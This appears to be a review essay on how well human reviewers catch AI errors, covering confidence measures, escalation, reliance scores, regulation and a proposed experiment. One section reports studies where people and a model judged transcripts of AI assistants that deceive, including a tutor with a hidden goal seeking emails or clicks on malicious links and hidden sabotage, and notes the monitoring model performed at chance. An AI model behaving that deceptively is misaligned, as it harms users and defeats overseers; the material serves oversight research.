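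As the first section described, the experts seldom revised their own scores, even when they doubted the AI's. This may not be a failure, because someone who scored a video correctly and then sees a wrong AI score should keep their own. The agreement question did not cover how sure the experts were of their own judgments, so the AUC of 0.77 measures error detection, not metacognitive sensitivity.

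### Evidence without a verdict

Few organizations can afford to have reviewers do all the work before they see the AI's. A cheaper option is to let an AI gather the evidence but hide its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them, and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Groups of about 72 raters then judged the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with different groups seeing different parts of the fact-checker's output.

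The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. Only 60.5% of the fact-checker's verdicts on these sentences were right, so raters who copied them would often have been wrong.

| What raters saw | Rater accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Rater accuracy when the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
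| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with nothing |
| Opposing arguments, each with a verdict | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing raters the AI's verdict and reasoning helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Raters who saw the verdict with only a confidence score also did significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Of the nine kinds of assistance, only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73%. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and showed no sign of doing harm when it was wrong.

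The freelancers already knew GPT-4's answer when they searched, so they could look for support for it. These raters saw no verdict, so a misleading conclusion could not affect how they read the quotations. The software guaranteed that each quotation came from the web page, but the evidence was not fully independent because the AI had chosen the quotations. The experiment also partly separates the effect of evidence from the effect of effort, because raters got the quotations without searching for them. The results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether the raters' confidence became more informative.

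The benefit also did not last. In a later round with the same pool of raters, unassisted accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 83%, up from 75% in the first round. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate overall. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. Practised raters may already have been finding the useful evidence themselves.

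### Which checks make confidence more informative

The most diagnostic checks in these experiments were those whose results the AI's answer could not determine. Correct code would have given a different balance for the charge with an equal refund, and the experts had their own scores before they saw the AI's. Rerunning a supplied example was much less diagnostic, because faulty code often passes it too. Confirming the individual claims in an argument was also much less diagnostic, since a wrong conclusion can rest on mostly true claims. Cross-examination falls in between, and how well it works depends on how consistent the model is when it is wrong.

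Even a diagnostic check may not restore the link between confidence and correctness. If a reviewer applies the test that fails half of the wrong outputs to 100 outputs from the earlier AI that is right 80% of the time, they reject ten with certainty and accept 90 with 89% confidence. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the reviewer is perfectly calibrated. But the ten remaining mistakes passed the same test as the 80 right outputs, so the reviewer can't tell them apart. AUROC2 is only 0.56, and all of the improvement over 0.50 comes from the confident rejections.

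Confidence is more useful when some outputs get a better test than others and the reviewer takes this into account. Suppose 80% of outputs are right, and a stronger test fails 90% of the wrong ones and none of the right ones, but the reviewer has time to test only half of the batch. An accepted output is then about 98% likely to be right if it passed the test and 80% likely if it went untested.

| | Weaker test on all 100 outputs | Stronger test on 50 outputs |
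|---|---|---|
| Errors caught, out of 20 | 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| AUROC2 if confidence reflects the test | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| AUROC2 if the reviewer is equally sure of every accepted output | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Accuracy is almost the same in both columns, but the second reviewer can say where most of the remaining errors are if their confidence depends on what the test could have revealed. The coding-agent experiment suggests that many people's confidence doesn't depend on this, since participants who had done only generic checks were presumably among those who rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

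None of these studies reports AUROC2 for people's confidence in their own verdicts, so this remains a conjecture. An experiment could test it by randomly assigning reviewers a strong or a weak test that takes the same time, and explaining what each can detect. If confidence depends on effort, it will be equally high after both tests, but if it depends on evidence, it will be higher after an output passes the strong one.

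## What happens when doubtful cases are passed on

A reviewer's confidence matters in practice when someone acts on it, usually through escalation. The reviewer settles the cases they feel sure about and passes the doubtful ones to a colleague, a specialist or a slower test. The doubtful cases then get a second look, but any mistakes in the cases the reviewer felt sure about reach whoever relies on the result.

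### Counting the errors that remain

If the reviewer with 200 outputs passes every low-confidence verdict to a second check that is always right, the only errors left are the wrong verdicts given with high confidence. The last column adds an ideal reviewer with an M-ratio of 1, who has the same d' as the assisted reviewer and gives high confidence to the same share of correct verdicts.

| | Unassisted | Assisted | Ideal reviewer with the assisted d' |
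|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes before the second check | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Cases passed on | 70 | 24 | 31 |
| Mistakes among those cases | 30 | 6 | 13 |
| Errors left | 30 | 24 | 17 |

The assisted arrangement is still better here because it leaves fewer errors and gives the second checker about a third of the work. Rejecting the assistant because the M-ratio had halved would therefore have been a mistake.

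But the lost efficiency adds about seven errors, the difference between 24 and 17. With the assistant, the second check removes only a fifth of the reviewer's mistakes, down from half without it. The effect is especially clear for wrong AI outputs that the reviewer accepts. Before any second check, the assistant halves their number from 30 to 15, but after the second check it reduces the number only from 15 to 12.

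### Comparing arrangements at the same workload

The three reviewers pass on different numbers of cases, and any reviewer can leave fewer errors by passing on more. A fair comparison therefore requires the same number of second checks for each reviewer.

To make one, the evaluator ranks the verdicts from least to most confident, passes them on in that order, and plots the errors left against the share of cases passed on. With a perfect second check, the curve starts at the reviewer's own number of mistakes and reaches zero when every case has been passed on. If confidence is uninformative, the curve is a straight line between those points. The more sensitive the reviewer, the further it drops below the line. (Machine-learning researchers draw a close relative, the risk–coverage curve, for models that can decline to answer.)

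Our reviewer used only two confidence levels, so the evaluator has to choose at random among verdicts with the same rating.

| Cases passed on, out of 200 | Unassisted | Assisted | Assisted, cases chosen at random | Ideal reviewer with the assisted d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 24 (12%) | 50 | 24 | 26 | 20 |
| 70 (35%) | 30 | 18 | 20 | 7 |
| 200 (100%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the ideal reviewer passes on only 24 cases, 20 errors are left. So about four of the seven extra errors remain at equal workload, and the other three arise because the ideal reviewer passes on more cases. The assisted reviewer's doubts are only slightly better than chance, since the 24 cases passed on contained six mistakes and 24 random cases would have contained three or four. The much wider gap at 70 cases is partly due to the rating scale. A reviewer who marked 176 verdicts "high" can't say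 which of them to recheck next, while the ideal reviewer in the table can rank them all.

The curves for assisted and unassisted work can also cross. A weaker assistant might reduce the reviewer's mistakes from 60 to 50 instead of 30 but have the same effect on confidence, so the reviewer would still be confident in 80% of their wrong answers. With 70 cases passed on, about 30 errors would remain, the same number as without the assistant. The organisation would therefore gain nothing from the rise in the reviewer's accuracy from 70% to 75%.

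### When the second checker can be wrong

Second checkers are rarely perfect, so replacing the reviewer's verdict with theirs helps only if they are right more often than the reviewer on the same cases.

The unassisted reviewer was right on 40 of the 70 cases they passed on, or 57%. The assisted reviewer was right on 18 of 24, or 75%. A colleague who gets 70% of these cases right would improve the unassisted reviewer's results and slightly worsen the assisted reviewer's. An ideal reviewer with the assisted d' would be right on 58% of the cases they passed on, so the loss of efficiency also means the organisation needs a better second checker. That person has to be accurate on the doubtful cases in particular, which may well be harder than average for everyone.

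### When a less accurate adviser is more useful

Li and Steyvers analysed a related choice, in which a person decides for each question whether to give their own answer or the AI's. The confidence that helps with this decision is the AI's. Their framework shows when a less accurate AI is worth using because its confidence is more informative.

The AI is right with probability θ. Its confidence, converted to log-odds, follows one normal curve when it is right and another with the same spread when it is wrong. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is d, and the AI's AUROC2 is Φ(d/√2). (This d compares the AI's right and wrong answers, so it isn't the reviewer's d'.) The person is right with probability h on every question, and knows it. They should follow the AI whenever its confidence implies a better than h chance of being right, and otherwise rely on themselves.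 Their final accuracy is then

h[θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = [logit(h) − logit(θ)]/d − d/2 and logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The first part covers the questions on which the AI isn't confident enough and the person answers alone. The second covers the AI's right answers that come with enough confidence for the person to adopt them.

Two hypothetical advisers show how the formula behaves. Adviser A is right 60% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.90. Adviser B is right 70% of the time and has an AUROC2 of 0.60.

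| Person's accuracy alone | Final accuracy with adviser A | Final accuracy with adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61% | 70% |
| 60% | 75% | 70% |
| 80% | 85% | 80% |

Li and Steyvers call a case an inversion when the less accurate adviser leads to better decisions. For this to happen, that adviser needs a large enough advantage in sensitivity, and the person needs to know enough to be a useful fallback. The person in the first row doesn't know enough and should nearly always defer to the adviser.

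The person must also know how often the AI is right at each level of confidence, and act on it. Li and Steyvers therefore describe their result as an upper limit on what people can achieve. A less obvious assumption is that the person does as well on questions where the AI is unsure as on others. If the same questions are hard for both, passing them to the person helps less.

In a test of the idea, 110 people watched three-second animations of falling dots and named the most common of four colours. They rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then revise their response. Each person worked with one of five simulated AIs for 100 trials. The last column comes from putting each group's unaided accuracy into the formula.

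| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC2 | People before advice | People after advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 78% |

People with the AI that was right 55% of the time did significantly better than those in the first three groups, whose AIs were right 66% of the time. All five groups came within about four points of the formula or matched it. (The true limit is somewhat higher, because people could also use variations in their own confidence, which this version of the formula ignores.)

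However, the conditions were favourable. Participants learned the right answer after every trial, which overseers seldom do. An AUROC2 of 0.99 is also far above the 0.70 to 0.85 typical of language models on factual questions. Roughly within that range, from 0.76 to 0.89, the gain was four points. Inversions may also be uncommon in practice. Li and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC2 across 102 versions of open language models on a reading test, so the more accurate model will usually have the more informative confidence.

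### Using the reviewer's confidence instead

The formula also applies with the roles changed. If θ and d describe the reviewer and h is the second checker's accuracy, it gives the overall accuracy when the second checker's verdicts replace the reviewer's doubtful ones.

Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tried both versions on existing data. The data came from 145 people, who had each sorted 200 distorted photographs into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and from 20 versions of older image classifiers, which had sorted the same photographs. Li and Steyvers paired each person with each classifier by computer and, for every photograph, took the answer from whichever of the two was usually more accurate at that level of confidence.

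Among people of equal accuracy, those with higher AUROC2 produced better combined results, and some less accurate people did better in combination than more accurate ones. The effect of human sensitivity (a coefficient of 0.06) was about as large as that of AI sensitivity (0.07). If these coefficients are in raw units, raising a person's AUROC2 by 0.1 would add only 0.6 percentage points to the combined accuracy. The gain may be even smaller in practice, because the researchers estimated each person's accuracy at each confidence level from the same photographs they used for scoring, while a manager would have to estimate it from an earlier batch.

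So the main result still applies. When someone uses a reviewer's confidence to decide whose answer to take, sensitivity adds value beyond accuracy. A useful fallback is also still needed, because a reviewer's doubts don't help if the second checker does no better than guessing.

Two of the formula's assumptions don't carry over so easily. The first is that a second check takes no time or computing, so with a perfect second checker, following the formula would mean passing on every case. Li and Steyvers suggest adding penalties for time and computing, for example when a small model is used first and a slower one only if the small model's confidence is low. Until someone has set such penalties, the curve of remaining errors is more useful for deciding how many cases to pass on. The second assumption is that the two parties' mistakes are independent. If the AI's explanation misled a reviewer,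 a colleague who reads it may make the same mistake.

### Telling users how informative the AI's confidence is

People can use an AI's confidence well only if they know how far to trust it. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Metacognitive sensitivity* that an AI system should show users its long-run sensitivity, along with its answer, its confidence in that answer and its usual accuracy.

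Lee and colleagues start from experiments in which pairs of people judged which of two displays contained a patch of higher contrast. Pairs with similar eyesight did better together than the better member did alone, and a model in which they shared their confidence explained this best. When one member was much worse, the pair did worse than the better member alone. Later research found that pairs gained more when their average sensitivity was higher. Lee and colleagues infer that stated confidence helps a partner only if it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and a user can't tell whether it is from a single "90% sure".

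They present no new data, and they acknowledge that a meta-d' of 3.2 on its own would mean nothing to most users. They suggest a thermometer-like scale from no sensitivity to high sensitivity, or five to ten minutes of training with one sensitive and one insensitive AI. They leave open whether this would help more than reporting accuracy alone, and whether the AI itself or an outside monitor should do the reporting. They also suggest that users may find the M-ratio easier to interpret, because its ideal value is 1. The M-ratio would be a poor choice, because it measures the AI's efficiency, and a user deciding whether to believe "90% sure" needs to know its sensitivity.

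Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, came close to testing the proposal. Their 89 participants judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting, rated their confidence, saw an artificial adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. Each participant completed 54 trials with each of seven advisers, which the researchers built from that participant's own record. Two advisers differed from the participant in accuracy (one higher, one lower), two in confidence (one higher, one lower), and two in how well their confidence tracked their accuracy (one closely, one not at all). The seventh matched the participant in all three respects.

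In the first experiment, 46 people learned about two advisers only from feedback after each trial, and they didn't notice which adviser's confidence was informative. In the second, 43 people also saw each adviser's accuracy, average confidence and a graph of its sensitivity beforehand, and they could tell the difference. Yet overall they came no closer to the best possible use of the advice, as calculated with a Bayesian model. With the highly sensitive adviser, accuracy rose by 15 points in the informed group, six short of the model, and by 11 points in the other group, eight short. Telling users about sensitivity may therefore help a little, but not knowing about it wasn't the main obstacle. In both experiments, people moved only about a third of the way towards the adviser's answer, although the advisers were on average as accurate as they were and they should have weighted both answers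 equally.

### Who makes good use of a second opinion

Zonca and colleagues also found that people whose confidence tracked their accuracy more closely made better use of advice. This held when they controlled for accuracy and when they measured efficiency instead of sensitivity. Overconfident people made worse use of advice.

Participants differed widely in how much they gained from advice. The third who used advice best improved by 13 points on average. The third who used it worst gained between nothing and two points from most advisers, and lost four points with the inaccurate one. But Zonca and colleagues grouped people by how well they used advice, not by metacognitive skill, so the figures don't show how much that skill helps. The researchers also didn't train participants to monitor themselves better, so it is unknown whether training would improve their use of advice. Part of the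 link between metacognitive skill and good use of advice may also come from how the researchers defined good use. The Bayesian model accounts for how informative a person's confidence is, so people who relied on uninformative confidence scored worse.

This matters for oversight when the second checker's verdict goes back to the original reviewer as a suggestion. Reviewers can notice a problem without changing their answer, like the teaching experts who doubted the AI's scores but seldom revised their own. A reviewer who is poor at recognising their mistakes may pass on the wrong cases and then give too little weight to the reply. An organisation can avoid the second problem by making the second checker's verdict final.

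### When people and AI find the same cases hard

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether passing an AI's doubtful cases to people works on a broad range of tasks. The researchers assembled 1,886 items from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. A total of 420 lay raters took part, and the researchers compared their majority answer on each item with the AI's. They left out one source on which the AI was almost always right, used 40% of the remaining items to set rules for choosing between the AI and people, and tested those rules on the other 952.

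The AI alone was right on 68.9% of the test items, the raters on 49.9% and the best combination on 69.3%. The gain over the AI alone is about four items. Xu and colleagues estimate that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect that small, so the result is compatible with no benefit.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, which limited the room for improvement. Choosing perfectly between the human and AI answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The rules achieved very little of this improvement, and they kept the AI's answer on 93% to 99% of items.

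One reason is that the AI mostly doubted items that people also found hard. On the 122 test items where it was least confident for each type of task, the AI was right 38% of the time and the raters' majority 35%. In this situation, a second checker brings no benefit on average, even if the first party's doubts are well founded. Accuracy on these items could have reached 53%, but only by knowing which of the two to believe each time.

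The raters' confidence was only modestly useful. After the researchers recalibrated it, its average squared error was 0.222, compared with 0.25 for someone who said "50% sure" every time.

On the tasks closest to oversight, the AI's confidence did not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Human raters and the AI read conversations or records of an AI assistant's actions and judged whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI's confidence had an AUROC2 of about 0.50 on these 306 items, which is chance level, compared with 0.81 on a mixed set of 191 low-confidence items. The 0.81 may be partly due to the mixture, because some of the sources were far harder than others. On one set involving hidden sabotage, the AI was right 58% of the time and the human raters 42%. Two-thirds of the records in that set were deceptive, so calling every record suspicious would have been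 more accurate than either.

But people and the AI often made different mistakes on these tasks. In conversations with a tutor that had a hidden goal, people noticed social manipulation, such as attempts to get someone's email address, while the AI detected technical threats, such as suspicious links. Xu and colleagues suggest choosing which cases to pass on by their type instead of by confidence. They found these patterns by reading the disagreements afterwards, so the suggestion needs testing on new cases.

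Seeing the AI's answers may do little to help a second checker catch its errors. When raters saw the AI's two most likely answers to the low-confidence items, their accuracy rose from 44% to 61% on items the AI got right. On items the AI got wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19% to 25%, and that increase could be due to chance.

In another arrangement, GPT-5-mini split each item into smaller questions, passed those it was less than 80% sure about to human reviewers, and combined the answers. This helped with some fact-finding but gave the wrong result on all 17 deception items in the test. In one item, a tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten questions about gardening. None of them was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so no reviewer could assess this.

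The results might differ with expert reviewers or another model. In the earlier Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, people were right 80.6% of the time, the AI 87.7%, and the two combined 89.3%. People there were much closer to the AI in accuracy, so they were a more useful fallback.

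## What an oversight evaluation should report

To decide which cases to pass on, an organisation needs to know how many AI errors its reviewers catch and whether those reviewers are less confident when their own judgements are wrong. A log of approvals contains neither piece of information. Suppose an AI produces 100 outputs, five of them wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those five and a reviewer who rejects five at random both have a 95% approval rate, but the second lets through 4.75 of the five errors on average.

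In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed AI systems that carry out scientific research and found that almost all of them still have a person approve a hypothesis, some code or a draft. If that person records only acceptances and rejections, they write, "an approved artifact and a rubber-stamped one are indistinguishable in the record". They think the missing measure is a calibration metric, but a reviewer can be well calibrated without knowing which verdicts are mistaken. They also call for a recorded standard of discrimination, which is closer to what an evaluator needs. Measuring discrimination requires outputs already known to be right or wrong.

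### Rules that take reviewers' ability for granted

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents and argues that they rest on an untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green reads the research as showing that people cannot reliably perform any of the oversight tasks these policies assign. A nominal human check may therefore make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. Green proposes that agencies be required to publish evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

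Green's evidence predates today's language models, and later results are more mixed. The teaching experts and the people using a coding agent each caught around 40% of the errors. Nobody could have predicted that figure from a rule requiring a competent person to check the output, so the mixed results strengthen Green's case for testing each arrangement.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy: what AI assurance needs to establish in public services*, found a similar gap in 37 UK and EU documents. The documents call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and acceptance thresholds to the organisations involved. One UK testing framework gives an illustrative threshold, which is that reviewers should judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A reviewer who accepts everything would give a score of 100%, so meeting the threshold is weak evidence of the AI's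 quality unless someone has first tested the reviewer.

EU law leaves the same question open. Article 14 of the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on AI, but someone can be aware of that tendency without knowing which outputs they wrongly accepted. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors. It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Systems for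 public authorities that are already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030.

### Scoring reliance on right and wrong advice

Researchers who study AI advice have developed their own measures of whether people follow it when they should. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 such studies and found that the measures are still fragmented.

One influential approach comes from Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final answer. Schemmer and colleagues want the first answer because, without it, a researcher can't tell whether someone followed good advice or had already reached the same conclusion. They then calculate two scores, for which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas:

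- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person ended up right, out of those in which they began wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person stayed right, out of those in which they began right and the AI was wrong.

Reporting these scores separately is useful because they can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher RAIR than explanations based on features alone, but to lower RSR than no explanation. A single average could have hidden the lower RSR. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one type of advice and 3.8 with another, but people did not override wrong advice more often with explanations (37.7% of the time)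 than without them (40.0%).

RAIR and RSR leave out every case in which the person's first answer matched the AI's. In an invented example, a reviewer answers 100 yes-or-no questions.

| | AI right (80 cases) | AI wrong (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| First answer matched the AI's, and the reviewer kept it | 50 | 12 |
| First answer differed, and the reviewer switched to the AI's | 18 | 2 |
| First answer differed, and the reviewer kept it | 12 | 6 |

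RAIR is 18/30, or 60%, and RSR is 6/8, or 75%. Despite these fairly high scores, the reviewer accepted 14 of the AI's 20 errors. Both scores exclude 12 of those errors because the reviewer initially agreed with the AI. Final accuracy is 74%, below the deference baseline of 80%. Leaving out agreements also makes error detection look better than it is, since d' is 0.93 among the disagreements but 0.51 over all 100 cases.

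Schemmer and colleagues reasonably exclude these cases, because nobody can tell whom a person relied on when the person and the AI gave the same answer. But an overseer's job includes catching errors they would have made themselves. Many reviewers also never give a first answer of their own, which both scores require. Neither score uses confidence ratings, so they can't be used to identify which verdicts deserve a second look.

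### A proposal for scoring debate judges

An informal 2025 proposal for AI debate does include confidence. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. Under the proposal, the judge would also rate the truth of each subclaim on a slider and state their confidence, so one debate would provide many small judgments. An evaluator could then calculate d', meta-d' and the M-ratio for each judge, and might find that a judge picked the right winner while believing several false claims.

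The proposal has no supporting data, and some of its details need work. Subclaims in the same debate depend on one another. A judge who misunderstands the topic may get ten of them wrong at once, so ten judgments from one debate carry less information than ten from separate debates. Turning slider ratings into verdicts also requires a cut-off, which brings back the problems of splitting a scale. The answer key is unclear too. The proposal sometimes contrasts true subclaims with false ones and sometimes truthful subclaims with manipulative ones, and these contrasts differ because a true statement can be manipulative.

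Its benchmarks are the weakest part. It calls an M-ratio of about 0.8 good and typical of experts, and one below 0.5 poor, but offers no validation of these cut-offs in oversight tasks. By these cut-offs, the assisted reviewer in the worked example would be poor and the unassisted one excellent, although the assisted arrangement left fewer errors after a second check. (The proposal also equates a d' of 1 with about 75% correct. For an unbiased judge of true and false claims, it would be 69%.)

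### A reporting table

The table below synthesizes the research described so far and is not an established standard. The last column applies it to the assisted reviewer from the worked example, who checked 100 right and 100 wrong outputs.

| What to report | Why | Assisted reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Deference baseline | Accuracy of 95% may mean only that the AI was right 95% of the time | 50%, against the reviewer's 85% |
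| Hits and false alarms on seeded errors, as counts | A reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more outputs, and counts show how few errors a rate may rest on | 85 of 100 wrong outputs rejected, and 15 of 100 right ones |
| d' and criterion | A reviewer who can't see the errors needs a different remedy from one who is too lenient | d' 2.07 (95% interval 1.6 to 2.5), criterion 0 |
| AUROC2 with its interval | It shows whether confidence can pick out verdicts to recheck, but with few mistakes it is very imprecise | 0.55 (0.47 to 0.62), from 30 mistakes |
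| M-ratio, only where d' is clearly above zero | It shows whether confidence has kept pace with performance, but is unstable when d' is small | 0.43, with 1 near the edge of the plausible range |
| Calibration | A manager needs to know how often this reviewer is right when they say "80% sure" | Right on 86% of "high" verdicts and 75% of "low" ones; no percentages to compare them with |
| Errors left at a stated escalation rate | This is closest to what the people relying on the outputs will experience | 24, after passing on 12% of cases to a perfect checker |
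| Exclusions | Dropping people or cases can remove the best or worst performers and leave groups that are no longer comparable | None |

The evaluator should calculate AUROC2 for each person before averaging. Reporting AUROC2 separately for acceptances is also useful, because those are the verdicts that let AI errors through. Counts of seeded errors are more useful when broken down by severity, because a reviewer who catches 90% of spelling mistakes and 10% of dangerous dosages may have a decent overall hit rate.

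The smaller the batch, the larger d' must be before the M-ratio is worth reporting. With 100 right and 100 wrong outputs, an unbiased reviewer's d' has a standard error of about 0.2. This error alone makes the M-ratio uncertain by about 36% when d' is 0.5, 18% when it is 1.05 and 10% when it is 2.07. Rahnev's advice to aim for a d' above 1 therefore sets a sensible minimum for batches of this size.

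For escalation, the evaluator should report both the share of cases passed on and the rule for choosing them. Yorke tested a rule that would send a classification to a person if GPT-4o scored it below 0.99. Eight versions of the same setup classified 1,200 parliamentary questions with accuracies between 68.2% and 70.3%, but the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of their outputs. Some of this variation could reflect how Yorke extracted the scores, because when the model reasoned before answering, the score may have come from a point before its final answer. Nobody reviewed the flagged outputs, so the study covers reviewers' workload but not their skill.

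*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a fuller example for this row. Its method sets a reliability target, finds the rule that meets it with the least human review, and then tests that fixed rule on new cases. Two AI agents that audited patient records were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. To meet a 76% target, the more accurate agent needed people to review 39.2% of its cases, while the other needed only 29.6%. The method takes a model of human oversight as an input, so it doesn't test the reviewers, but an evaluator could apply the same procedure to a reviewer's confidence. The evaluator would choose the confidence cut-off on one batch of cases and count the remaining errors on another, so that a cut-off that happened to suit the first batch wouldn't make the result look better than it is.

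The evaluator should also describe what reviewers could inspect, because a low hit rate can reflect limited access as much as limited skill. Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback after seeing only the program's visible output, and the agent never completed the full task. Many faults inside the code could have produced the same output, so people couldn't locate the cause.

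### An experiment with graded assistance

To fill the gap noted earlier, an experiment could assign people to several levels of AI help and measure their confidence in each verdict. The results could show whether, as help makes reviewers more accurate, they become less able to tell which of their verdicts are wrong, and at what level of help this starts.

The evaluator would start with 400 outputs from a current model in one specialist field, 200 of them wrong. The model should be current because newer models may make errors that are harder to spot than those of the 2023 to 2025 models used in most of the experiments above. The reviewers should be specialists in the field. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, but they often have no knowledge of their own that could conflict with the AI's answer.

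An AI assistant would then help with the review at four levels.

| Level | What the reviewer sees beside the output |
|---|---|
| No help | Nothing |
| Evidence | Relevant passages, data or test results, without comment |
| Pointers | The same evidence, with the steps most worth checking marked |
| Verdict | All of the above, with a recommendation to accept or reject and the reasons |

The evaluator divides the outputs into four sets of 100, each with 50 wrong outputs and a similar range of difficulty. Every reviewer works through all four sets, with a different level of help for each, and the pairing of sets with levels rotates between reviewers. With 40 reviewers, ten see each output at each level. No one sees an output twice, and a difference between levels can't come from one level having easier outputs. The order of the levels should rotate too, since people who have got used to recommendations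 may check less carefully afterwards.

Evaluators have to prepare the assistant's material in advance, so that everyone at the same level sees the same thing. The material also has to contain enough errors to study. If the assistant gives the wrong recommendation on 20% of outputs, a reviewer who checks 100 outputs sees 20 wrong recommendations.

The reviewer accepts or rejects each output, then states the chance that this verdict is correct. The evaluation should penalize mistaken acceptances and mistaken rejections equally, so that reviewers have no reason to reject an output they think is probably right.

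If specialist reviewers are right on 75% of outputs without help and 85% with a recommendation, each would make about 25 mistakes without help and 15 with the recommendation. If AUROC2 is around 0.65, each reviewer's score would have a standard error of about 0.06 without help and 0.07 with the recommendation, which is too imprecise to judge individuals. But 40 reviewers would give about an 85% chance of detecting an average fall of 0.05 in AUROC2, even if the true change varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.05. That estimate is slightly optimistic because it ignores how the particular outputs chosen could affect the result. At five minutes per verdict, each reviewer would need about 33 hours and the whole group more than 1,300.

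An evaluation should mainly compare how many errors are left at each level when reviewers pass on the same share of cases, say 10%. AUROC2 and the M-ratio would then help show which of the earlier explanations fits the result, because some of those explanations predict different patterns across the levels.

### Planted errors and natural ones

Reviewers may catch an AI's natural errors less often than planted ones. When a researcher changes one line of a correct answer, the rest still supports the original line, and a careful reader can notice the mismatch. A model's own error may run through the whole answer, so every step agrees with the wrong conclusion. But planted errors can be harder to find if the researcher chooses subtle ones.

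The difference between planted and natural errors matters most when an organisation uses planted errors to estimate how many natural ones remain. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors and eight natural ones. If both kinds are equally easy to catch, there were about ten natural errors, and about two remain. If reviewers catch natural errors only half as often as planted ones, there were about 20, and about 12 remain.

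Half of the wrong outputs in the graded experiment could be natural errors, which researchers can collect by running the model on problems with known answers and keeping its mistakes. Reporting separate hit rates for natural and planted errors would show whether planted errors are a fair substitute in that field. It is also worth having specialists re-examine any output that the answer key marks correct but several reviewers confidently reject, in case the key is wrong.

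A batch in which half the outputs are wrong may also make reviewers more alert than usual. To test this, the evaluator could give a separate group of 40 reviewers 100 outputs each, only five of them wrong. Five errors are too few to score each reviewer individually, but the group would make 200 judgments of wrong outputs, enough to estimate its hit rate to within about seven percentage points. If that rate is much lower than in the main experiment, the main experiment's hit rates overstate how well reviewers would catch errors in ordinary work.

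Planting errors in live work would be more realistic still. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of weapons into luggage scans. The organisation would have to remove every planted error before anyone relied on the output. Reviewers who know about the practice may become more vigilant, which distorts a one-off test but is a benefit if the practice is permanent.

### Whether asking for confidence changes the review

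Reviewers who are asked to state their confidence after every verdict may think harder about the next one. They may also tire of the question and give the same number each time. In either case, the evaluation would describe reviewers who are asked about their confidence, and most reviewers at work are not.

An evaluator can measure how asking reviewers for their confidence affects their work by adding a control group that does the same review and never sees the question. The two groups must be made up of different people, because someone who answers the question on half of the outputs may carry the habit over to the rest. The evaluator can then compare the groups' hits, false alarms and time per output. If the question makes reviewers better at catching errors, an organisation can adopt it. If it makes them worse, the evaluator has to weigh the additional missed errors against the value of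 the ratings.

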